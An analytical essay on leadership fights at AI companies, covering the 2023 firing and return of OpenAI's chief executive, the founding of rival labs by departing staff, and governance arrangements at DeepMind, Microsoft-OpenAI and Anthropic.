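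The directors also made mistakes unrelated to the company's structure. They were counting on Murati's support, but by Hagey's account they never told her why they had fired Altman, even when they asked her to replace him. They stayed silent in public partly to protect her as a source. That can explain why they said little to the staff, but not why they kept their reasons from Murati, since the complaints were largely hers. Murati blamed the way they handled the dismissal for "complete and utter chaos". Toner criticised Murati in return, testifying that she had waited to see which side would win without realising that she would decide the outcome. Sutskever called the process rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

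These mistakes make the episode a less clear-cut demonstration that legal authority is worthless against staff and suppliers. A board that had Murati on its side and gave employees specific reasons on the first day might have kept most of them. Then Nadella's offer would have attracted far fewer people. But even a well-run dismissal would have needed the consent of people who had no vote, and the directors had planned only for the vote. (The staff had this influence because OpenAI could not build its products without them, which may not stay true if AI takes over more of their work.)

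### What the directors fired him for

The testimony gives little support to the view, which outside observers quickly adopted, that the firing was a fight about AI safety in which directors close to effective altruism tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. Toner described the start of the affair at the 2026 trial. According to Robertson and Lopatto's live coverage (2026), she said that Sutskever had come to her with serious concerns and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any single event. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives her best-known example, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media.

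McCauley made much the same complaint. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes prerecorded testimony, evidently hers, that Altman's deceptions had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

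Safety does come up in the complaints, mostly because Altman allegedly misled people about it. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board reviewed new models before release. According to Hagey's report, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and the directors did not hear about the breach from Altman. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, to skip the review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*..., recounts that when a lawyer asked her whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk, objects to the alleged lie about the lawyers but does not think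 that skipping the review was a crazy decision.

Mowshowitz calls the story that Altman was fired over safety a false narrative that Altman's allies spread. He isn't neutral, since he worries about AI risk himself, and a botched coup by people with that worry would embarrass others who share it. But OpenAI, which he criticises at length, also denies that product safety was the cause. Because they are opponents, their agreement on this deserves more weight than either's claim alone.

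Personal rivalry explains more of the firing than the directors publicly acknowledged. According to Hagey, Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research. Sutskever testified that Altman told the two of them conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run, which he regarded as lying. Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Both complaints concern authority as well as honesty. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had just gained a rival for his job, which gave him a personal reason to find Altman untrustworthy.

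OpenAI's lawyers also suggested a rivalry between companies. They pointed to Toner's article and asked Sutskever about her past connection to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The merger talks support this suggestion less than they appear to. All the testimony places them after the firing, when the board needed new leaders quickly, and Sutskever opposed the merger although he had pressed for the firing.

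The evidence that control of advanced AI was at stake is weak. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at using power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians, but he was describing his views in 2025. In the parts of his 2023 memo that the lawyers discussed, he wrote about lies, favouritism and executives set against each other, which are complaints that directors of any large company might hear about a chief executive. By the likelihood-ratio test, such complaints barely support the claim that rivalry over AI control drives leaders apart, because they would be almost as common without that rivalry.

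The directors were defending their ability to supervise Altman. They could not oversee a chief executive who decided what they knew and who, if Hagey is right, misquoted one director to get rid of another. The fight was over control of a company that happened to build AI. The main exception is Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could serve its purpose. A director of an ordinary business would hardly say this, but she could because OpenAI's charter put the benefit of humanity ahead of the company's survival. But she made the remark after the firing, so it shows what she would accept to keep Altman out, not why she voted to fire him.

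### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. A special committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the work, and OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

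OpenAI's summary and the former directors' testimony both attribute the firing to a loss of trust, and Sutskever himself conceded that the board acted hastily. The two accounts differ mainly on how bad Altman's conduct was. The summary concluded that it did not require removal, but that is a high bar, since directors may replace a chief executive simply because they no longer believe him. Mowshowitz argues that if Hagey's facts are right, any responsible board would have voted as this one did. OpenAI's summary doesn't discuss those facts, so it doesn't contradict any of them specifically.

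Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. That gave them a motive to find a middle way, but it isn't evidence that they acted improperly. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. WilmerHale had interviewed him, but he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Outsiders can't judge it either, because OpenAI released only its own summary.

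Altman denies the central charge. He testified in court that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he disagreed with them, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The four are not independent witnesses. Sutskever relied on Murati for much of what he told the directors, and the directors relied on him. Mowshowitz suspects that Hagey's article also draws heavily on Murati. If Murati was mistaken about an incident, the error could appear in the memo, the board's reasoning and the press without anyone having checked it.

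But some of the accusations come from people who were in a position to know. Toner checked the safety approvals herself. McCauley knew whether she had said that her colleague should go. Murati has now repeated under oath what she told Sutskever about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and according to Hagey, OpenAI's head lawyer denied making the statement about the model that Altman attributed to him. These incidents are enough to explain why directors stopped trusting Altman. Given the evidence, the story about Y Combinator should count for almost nothing.

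### Whether Altman came out weaker or stronger

On one reading, the crisis worked as a check on Altman's power. The board showed that it could dismiss a celebrated chief executive without warning. To return, Altman had to accept an outside investigation and a board on which he did not sit. One of its three members, D'Angelo, had voted to fire him. Before the firing, Altman could count on two of the board's six votes, his own and Brockman's, but he returned without a vote.

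Mowshowitz reads the same events as the moment when Altman took effective control. Altman says the board can fire him, but Mowshowitz writes that this now means "very little" in practice. In his view, the company was then purged of people who opposed Altman or took the risks of AI most seriously. As evidence, he cites the departure of most of its strongest researchers on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI enforced by threatening to take back former employees' equity. He also cites OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, a change it completed in October 2025.

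The formal limits on Altman did not last long. When OpenAI published the WilmerHale summary, it also returned him to the board and added three new directors. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo was still on the board. Sutskever, who had organised the dismissal, left the company in May 2024, and Murati, who had supplied his evidence, left later that year. Both left to found their own AI companies.

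How much the new directors owed to Altman is less clear. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed him on his terms for coming back, which included replacing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Altman said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people, which can be true even though he set terms. If Nadella did have a say in the new board, some of the power the old directors lost went to Microsoft rather than Altman. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024.

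The departures that Mowshowitz calls a purge may have had other causes. Researchers were receiving generous offers elsewhere, and some wanted to start companies. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. But he had reason to be tactful, because when he testified he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Mowshowitz also acknowledges that OpenAI kept many excellent people working on alignment and safety, and that it handled its releases more responsibly than many of its competitors.

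Murati's testimony about the months after the crisis supports his larger point better than the departures do. She said that after Altman returned, he kept putting off big decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear. She had complained about this behaviour more than any other colleague, and by her account the firing it caused did not correct it.

The outcome was consolidation by the definition used here. Within four months Altman had his job and his board seat back, and three of the four directors who had supported firing him had lost their seats. The board kept the legal right to fire him, but future directors would have to consider what had happened to those three. Musk's lawsuit, which asked a court to remove Altman, did not change the outcome because the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

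"Effective control" still overstates what Altman won. He had no powers of his own on the weekend of the crisis, and won because Murati, several hundred employees and Microsoft preferred him to the alternative. Murati, at least, did so while distrusting him. A later board that won over the same supporters first could leave him without their support, as the old directors were. Mowshowitz, though alarmed by the result, thinks Altman won because his opponents handled the conflict badly, and that Altman had himself made the elementary mistake of letting three friendly directors leave without replacing them.

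## Departures that created rival AI companies

Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI within a year of Altman's return in November 2023, and each founded a competing company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had earlier founded a competitor together after leaving OpenAI around the end of 2020.

Departures like these are evidence of rivalry over AI control only if control was the reason for them. People may leave after a dispute over control, meaning who decides, or over direction, meaning what the company should build and how. Some leave because the chief executive dismisses them, and many leave for an ordinary opportunity, such as a better offer or an idea for a start-up. These categories overlap, since someone who loses an argument about direction often asks for more power over later decisions. People who leave also have reasons to be polite about their motives, since they may still own shares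 in the old company and may want to hire people who stayed.

### Anthropic

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said his group had left OpenAI over the question of how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly. He denied that they had left over the company's deal with Microsoft or its turn to commercial products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He considered it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and carry out his own.

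The memo that Sutskever wrote for OpenAI's directors in 2023 contains a less flattering version. According to the passage lawyers read aloud in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had not taken a firm position on either demand. Sutskever testified that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. His overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but he admitted that he did not have "precise enough knowledge" of what they were.

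This claim deserves only moderate weight. Sutskever wrote it about three years after Dario Amodei left, in a memo meant to get Altman dismissed, and much of the memo repeats what Murati had told him. She was his source for the preceding story, in which Altman set her against Daniela Amodei, but OpenAI's lawyer did not ask where the one about Dario came from. Sutskever was also a party to the quarrel, which the memo describes as Dario against Brockman and Sutskever. As chief scientist, he would have lost authority to anyone who ran all the research. Still, his target was Altman, so he had little reason to invent a demand by Dario, though he may have made it sound more unreasonable than it was.

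The two accounts are easy to reconcile. Someone who thinks a company is developing AI in the wrong way needs authority over its research to change that, and Amodei may have asked for that authority, failed to get it and left. It is unclear how much he wanted it for its own sake. In January 2026, *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, published in the technology newsletter Sources, noted that none of Anthropic's co-founders had quit. This is weak evidence in his favour, because it would be surprising if they had followed a man who mainly wanted to be in charge.

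Leaving did not reduce Amodei's influence. Three years later OpenAI's directors were discussing whether his company should take over the leadership of theirs.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever testified that he left OpenAI to pursue a "big new vision" in a new company, Safe Superintelligence, whose purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research". Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* instead attributes his resignation to disagreement with OpenAI's commercial direction, but cites no evidence. Under these explanations, his exit would reflect either an ordinary opportunity or a dispute over direction.

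Both explanations leave out Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier. If the firing had succeeded, Sutskever would have been a director and the chief scientist of a company with far more computing power than any start-up could buy, and he could have pursued a new kind of research there. His vision may well have been real, but it probably seemed better suited to a new company because he had lost the old one. He and Altman still had some contact after he left. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that they had last spoken ten months to a year earlier.

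According to Verdict, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation within its first year, and by April 2025 it was valued at $32 billion without having released a product. Meta then tried to buy the company and failed. In June 2025 Daniel Gross, one of its co-founders, left to join Meta, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive.

Nobody has reported a quarrel between Gross and Sutskever. Meta seems to have hired the people running a laboratory it could not buy, and to have done so more than once. Verdict repeats a rumour that Meta also recruited Andrew Tulloch from Murati's company after she turned down an offer to buy it. A rich outsider can therefore break up a group whose members get along, so counting every co-founder's exit as a split makes AI companies look more quarrelsome than they are.

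### Thinking Machines

Murati said she was leaving OpenAI to make time for her own exploration, and in February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile from an investment firm's research arm, reports that the lab started with roughly 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. It quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that people who liked research were having to work on products instead. Murati's five co-founders were John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, all formerly of OpenAI. Schulman, who also co-founded OpenAI, left it for Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed there about six months, according to Inc. Russia.

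Murati sought much stronger control rights than Altman had in November 2023, though the events of that month may not have been her reason. The Information, citing documents shown to potential investors, reported that her board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, she would cast five of the nine votes. Adding directors would not help her opponents, because each new director's vote would also add one to hers. In July 2025 her company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion.

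Tulloch left for Meta that autumn. The main split came in January 2026. Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a partial repost of a longer news report, describes a meeting on 12 January between Murati, Zoph, Metz and a leading researcher, Sam Schoenholz. The three men were unhappy that the company was releasing products more slowly than its rivals and struggling to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. They had urged Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, but the talks had not led to a deal.

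They also wanted Zoph, the chief technology officer, to have more decision-making power. According to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, Murati responded by asking why Zoph had not been doing his job in recent months. She fired him on the Wednesday, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring all three.

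Murati and Zoph disagree about why she fired him. She told staff it was for poor performance and speaking with competitors, according to *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* (Woo and Palazzolo). *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) relays another report that she cited "unethical conduct". The Journal's sources said she had learned the previous summer of his relationship with a junior colleague, who did not report to him. Zoph says the company never gave him performance or conduct as reasons, and dismissed him only after it learned he was leaving. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that he had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving.

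Everyone who gave an account had a reputation or a funding round to protect, but the accounts conflict less than they seem to. The charge that Zoph spoke with competitors is plausible, since he had been talking to Altman since October, according to Infinity Compliance, and Simo said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Murati may have had good grounds to dismiss him and still have acted that week because he was about to leave.

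Money is a simpler explanation for the others. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering enormous pay packages. The same person suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. Kahn and Goldman add that young laboratories may struggle to get enough chips for their researchers, and that shares in these companies are harder to sell. These pressures would give people reason to leave a start-up even if nobody there wanted more power.

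About nine more of Thinking Machines' roughly 100 employees soon joined OpenAI or had offers from it. In July 2026 Lilian Weng stepped down because of stress and illness, the fourth of the six co-founders to leave within a year. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better ones. Murati had attracted researchers in 2025 who were tired of making products, but several of those who left a year later thought she was making too few.

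### xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. By 28 March 2026 all of them had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, which The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes as an AI safety fund. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 after a Lyme disease diagnosis.

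The other seven left within about seven weeks. On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Tony Wu announced his exit the following Monday and Jimmy Ba a day later. Toby Pohlen left in the weeks that followed, shortly after taking charge of a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were the last to go.

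Those who left xAI said little about their reasons. Arroyo (2026) reports in *xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu join exodus from Musk's AI startup* that Ba and Wu both thanked Musk. Wu wrote that a small team armed with AI could now "move mountains", which suggests he may have been planning a start-up. Ba wrote that he needed to rethink the big picture, though The Next Web says he resigned amid tension over demands for better models. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, says the exact reasons for the departures are unclear and mentions Musk's frustration with the popularity of xAI's chatbot companions.

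Musk presented the exits as part of a plan. He told staff in February that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company than the later ones, and a month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats this as an attempt to play down the loss. The reports do not establish whether Musk pushed out any of the eleven, but he clearly did remove people from the wider staff. The Information later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the SpaceX deal, some laid off or fired and others by choice.

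xAI's co-founders left just as the company gained a huge valuation and access to SpaceX's money. The Next Web argues that xAI's problems must therefore be organisational, but that doesn't follow, because a high valuation can make it easier to leave, especially for people who have already earned their shares. The same article says that Meta had offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years. No one who left has publicly accused Musk of wanting too much control over advanced AI, as Sutskever and Brockman did in 2017. They may have agreed with him, or people who join a company that Musk already controls may not expect to argue about it.

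### Sorting the departures

Some senior people leave to found AI companies without any sign of a dispute. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop. IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, backed the start-up. By contrast, three of the five founders of H Company, a French start-up, left citing "operational differences". Verdict attributes their exit to investors having too much control over the company's direction.

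The table sorts these cases by the best available evidence. Dashes mark missing information.

| Who left, and when | Stated reason | Reported reason | Next company | What they took or kept | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, OpenAI, February 2018 | To pursue AI at Tesla | Other founders refused him control | xAI (2023) | Tesla and SpaceX | Control |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, around the end of 2020 | A different vision for developing AI | Amodei wanted to run research and have Brockman fired | Anthropic | A team of senior colleagues | Direction, possibly control |
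| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | A "big new vision" | Disagreement over commercial direction | Safe Superintelligence | A financial interest in OpenAI | Direction, after a lost fight for control |
| Mira Murati, OpenAI, September 2024 | Time for her own exploration | Possible disagreement over reorganisation | Thinking Machines | About 20 OpenAI colleagues | Ordinary opportunity |
| Three founders of H Company, 2024 | "Operational differences" | Too much control by investors | – | – | Control |
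| Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence, June 2025 | – | Meta hired him after failing to buy the company | Meta | – | Ordinary opportunity |
| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines, October 2025 | – | Meta recruited him | Meta | – | Ordinary opportunity |
| Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines, January 2026 | Was already leaving | Wanted more power; Murati cited performance and conduct | OpenAI | Two colleagues moved with him | Dismissal, after a dispute over control |
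| Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, Thinking Machines, January 2026 | – | Unhappy with direction; better pay | OpenAI | – | Direction or opportunity |
| Lilian Weng, Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Stress and illness | – | OpenAI | – | Illness |
| Kyle Kosic and Igor Babuschkin, xAI, 2024 and 2025 | – | – | OpenAI; an investment firm | – | Ordinary opportunity |
| Greg Yang, xAI, January 2026 | Lyme disease | – | – | – | Illness |
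| Jimmy Ba, xAI, February 2026 | To rethink the big picture | Tension over model performance | – | – | Possibly direction |
| Seven other xAI co-founders, February 2025 to March 2026 | Wu wanted a "next chapter" | Reorganisation, by Musk's account | – | – | Unclear |
| Jeff Dean, Google, August 2026 | To speed up science with AI | – | Discovery Loop | Backing from Alphabet | Ordinary opportunity |

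Musk's departure is the only one where documents from the time show people fighting over control of future AI. Zoph wanted more power, but over a company whose only product helped researchers adapt existing models. The H Company founders apparently resented their investors, which is common in any industry. Anthropic would be the most important second case, because Amodei cared a great deal about how people developed advanced AI. But the evidence that he sought control comes from an opponent who did not know the details.

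These cases over-represent well-known companies, since a senior researcher who quietly leaves a small laboratory gets no press coverage. All except H Company are American, so they provide little evidence about China. Kahn and Goldman point out that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not compete for the same pool of researchers, which removes one of the main pressures that split Thinking Machines.

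### When the loser leaves and when the leader stays

Before 2024, no one person controlled a majority of the votes on OpenAI's board, so people who disliked the leadership could try to change it by winning over directors. Sutskever succeeded for a few days. When such an attempt fails, the losers have a reason to leave together, because they already agree on what is wrong and what they would do instead. They then compete with the company they left. Amodei's group also left and became a competitor, but no one has shown that it tried to remove Altman first.

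Nobody at xAI could remove Musk, so a co-founder who disagreed with him could try to persuade him, accept his decision or leave. All eleven other co-founders left over a period of about two years, some for various other jobs and others without announcing one. Musk kept the same formal power, but the departures hurt him in other ways. The office-work agent reportedly went on hold when Pohlen left, and Musk publicly apologised to talented applicants whom xAI had turned away. Departures can therefore harm a company without reducing its leader's power over it.

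Thinking Machines does not fit either description neatly. Murati apparently had enough votes to defeat any opponent, yet a small faction still formed, made demands and left together for a competitor. Her control rights determined who would stay but did not prevent the dispute. They may have shortened it, because Zoph's group could not appeal to a board that might overrule her.

Sutskever's break with Altman most resembles a split in a ruling group. Both men sat on the board, so each could vote on the other's removal, and for a weekend it was unclear who would win. Amodei's departure is a weaker parallel because he had influence and a following but no board seat. He was more like a powerful minister than a member of the group that decides who rules.

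Zoph's dismissal looks more like a purge, in which a leader removes a subordinate who has become a threat. He had asked for more authority and was secretly in touch with a competitor, and two days later he was dismissed. The comparison holds only if his demands were the reason, which Murati denies. Most of the exits from xAI look like ordinary turnover, encouraged by the sale to SpaceX, since the co-founders had no means of threatening Musk. Counting all eleven as defections from a ruling group would include people who never belonged to one.

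### What the leavers carried away

People who lose leadership fights at AI companies have rarely lost much money as a result. Sutskever testified that his financial interest in OpenAI had risen in value since he left, though his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He had tried to fire OpenAI's chief executive and went on to found a competitor, but he still profited from the chief executive's success. Because he will be richer if OpenAI wins, he has less reason to keep fighting than someone who was left with nothing.

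The xAI co-founders may be in a similar position. SpaceX bought xAI entirely with its own stock, so anyone who owned xAI shares at the time of the sale received shares in a much larger company that was preparing to go public. The eleven co-founders' individual stakes are not known.

Investors have paid a great deal to back senior staff who leave large AI companies. Murati took about 20 colleagues from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, and raised $2 billion before the company had a product. Discovery Loop, which Dean founded with other senior people from Google, raised $1.2 billion in its first round and hired 43 staff, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The new companies can also lose staff to competitors. OpenAI rehired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz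 less than a year after Murati announced Thinking Machines, and some of her investors were reportedly rattled.

A company can try to make leaving more costly, as OpenAI did with non-disclosure agreements that could have silenced former employees. Sutskever, who kept his stake, described his departure in very mild terms.

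## Companies that did not split, and how often ordinary founders part

Leaders at some AI companies disagreed over control but stayed together, unlike those at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and xAI. Founders of start-ups outside AI also often part. Both facts weaken the case that control of AI drives people apart, but neither refutes it.

### Disputes that ended in a settlement

DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, a worry much like the one OpenAI's founders expressed in their 2017 emails. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, for a reported $650 million according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*, and covered its large losses. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their worry led them to propose, among other things, a nonprofit legal structure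 for DeepMind. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the talks were over, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays Parmy Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal.

The refusal caused no open break. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, stayed on as chief executive, and in 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory into DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined lab. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, had moved to a job at Google before the talks ended and now runs Microsoft's AI business.

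DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. They had sold their control rights in 2014, so Google did not need their consent for anything, and their laboratory was losing money and could not easily support itself. They could have quit, as Amodei's group had done at OpenAI a few months earlier, but would have left behind Google's computers and probably most of their staff.

Microsoft and OpenAI were more evenly matched. Their original agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. On paper, a few directors could therefore deny OpenAI's largest investor access to what might be the company's most valuable technology.

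The two companies kept rewriting this clause. In a history of the clause on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes The Information's report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved it only when its systems could earn the maximum returns due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This profit test made the clause much harder for the directors to use. In October 2025 the companies brought in an independent panel of experts to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Field reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that they dropped the clause in April 2026.

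In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft backed OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also gave up its position as exclusive cloud supplier and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had done well from the agreement.

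Microsoft and OpenAI could settle partly because the terms in dispute were easy to divide, so either company could concede on a cloud contract in return for a better expiry date. A chief executive's job can't be divided that way, which is one reason the dispute over Altman in November 2023 had to produce a loser. But Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies and neither could dismiss the other's leaders, so their bargain is more like a treaty between two states than an agreement inside a ruling group.

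OpenAI also needed the consent of officials it could not hire or fire. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both had a say in what happened to the nonprofit. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

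Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year before announcing that she did not object to the revised version, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta also let it go ahead. Under the conditions listed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a product. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not sit on the corporation's board.

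In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but they could not keep him out. The attorneys general of Delaware and California achieved much more with their legal powers over the company's restructuring. Seven hundred employees could not have overturned a decision by Delaware by threatening to move to Microsoft, and OpenAI could not safely complete the restructuring while the two states objected.

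It is unclear how much the settlement limits OpenAI's leaders. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. The condition about separate directors partly supports him, since it allows nearly all members of the supervising board to sit on the board they supervise. The terms may also change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it interfered with selling shares to the public. Nobody had to leave OpenAI over the restructuring, but that does not prove that the check on its leaders survived.

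### Leaderships that have held

Anthropic is the best example of a founding group that stayed together. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported that all seven co-founders were still at the company in April 2026. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* listed all seven in senior posts in late November, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

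Their formal arrangement now resembles a ruling group more closely than Altman's or Musk's position does. The seven belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide, even if Dario Amodei disagrees.

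But four founders could not dismiss Amodei as chief executive by themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders and ordinary shareholders elect the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company tried to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in it. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could vote to end the trust arrangement. If that vote works like other shareholder votes, it cannot now pass without the founders' support.

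Founder LLC cannot explain why the seven founders stayed together for their first five years, because Anthropic created it for the IPO. Equal ownership may have helped. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, so the largest holding is less than 2% bigger than the smallest. Dario Amodei's total, the largest, includes shares that he only votes on behalf of others. If the stakes were this equal from the start, no founder ever held the majority that Musk demanded in 2017, and none had an obviously smaller stake to resent.

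The founders had also chosen one another. People who leave a company together because they disagree with how it develops AI already hold similar views, so they have less to quarrel about. Two of the seven are brother and sister, and Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* quotes Daniela Amodei's remark that she and Dario have been "fighting and getting over it for almost 40 years". Staying is also easier when the company's value keeps rising. By the flotation each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, though all seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity.

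The new rules give founders another reason to stay, because one who quits or sells too many shares can lose their vote in Founder LLC. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that the founders' shares alone would have given them only a limited voice once the public could buy in, so each founder has power over the company mainly by acting with the others. Under the terms in the prospectus, the founders' special share begins to expire when two or fewer of them or their successors remain. After it has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder.

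The seven do not include Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. According to the prospectus, people often call him a co-founder, but he has no vote in Founder LLC. He was helping to run the company's experimental products division in April, and there is no sign that his exclusion has caused a quarrel.

The founders' unity does not show that they restrain one another. NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* predicts that they will stay in "ideological lockstep" with Dario Amodei, and cites former employees who found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. The column gives no example of a founder who gave way to Amodei against his or her own judgement, so this is a guess about how they behave in private. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the seven argue hard and compromise or the others always agree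 with Amodei, and they would stop him from doing something dangerous only if they argue.

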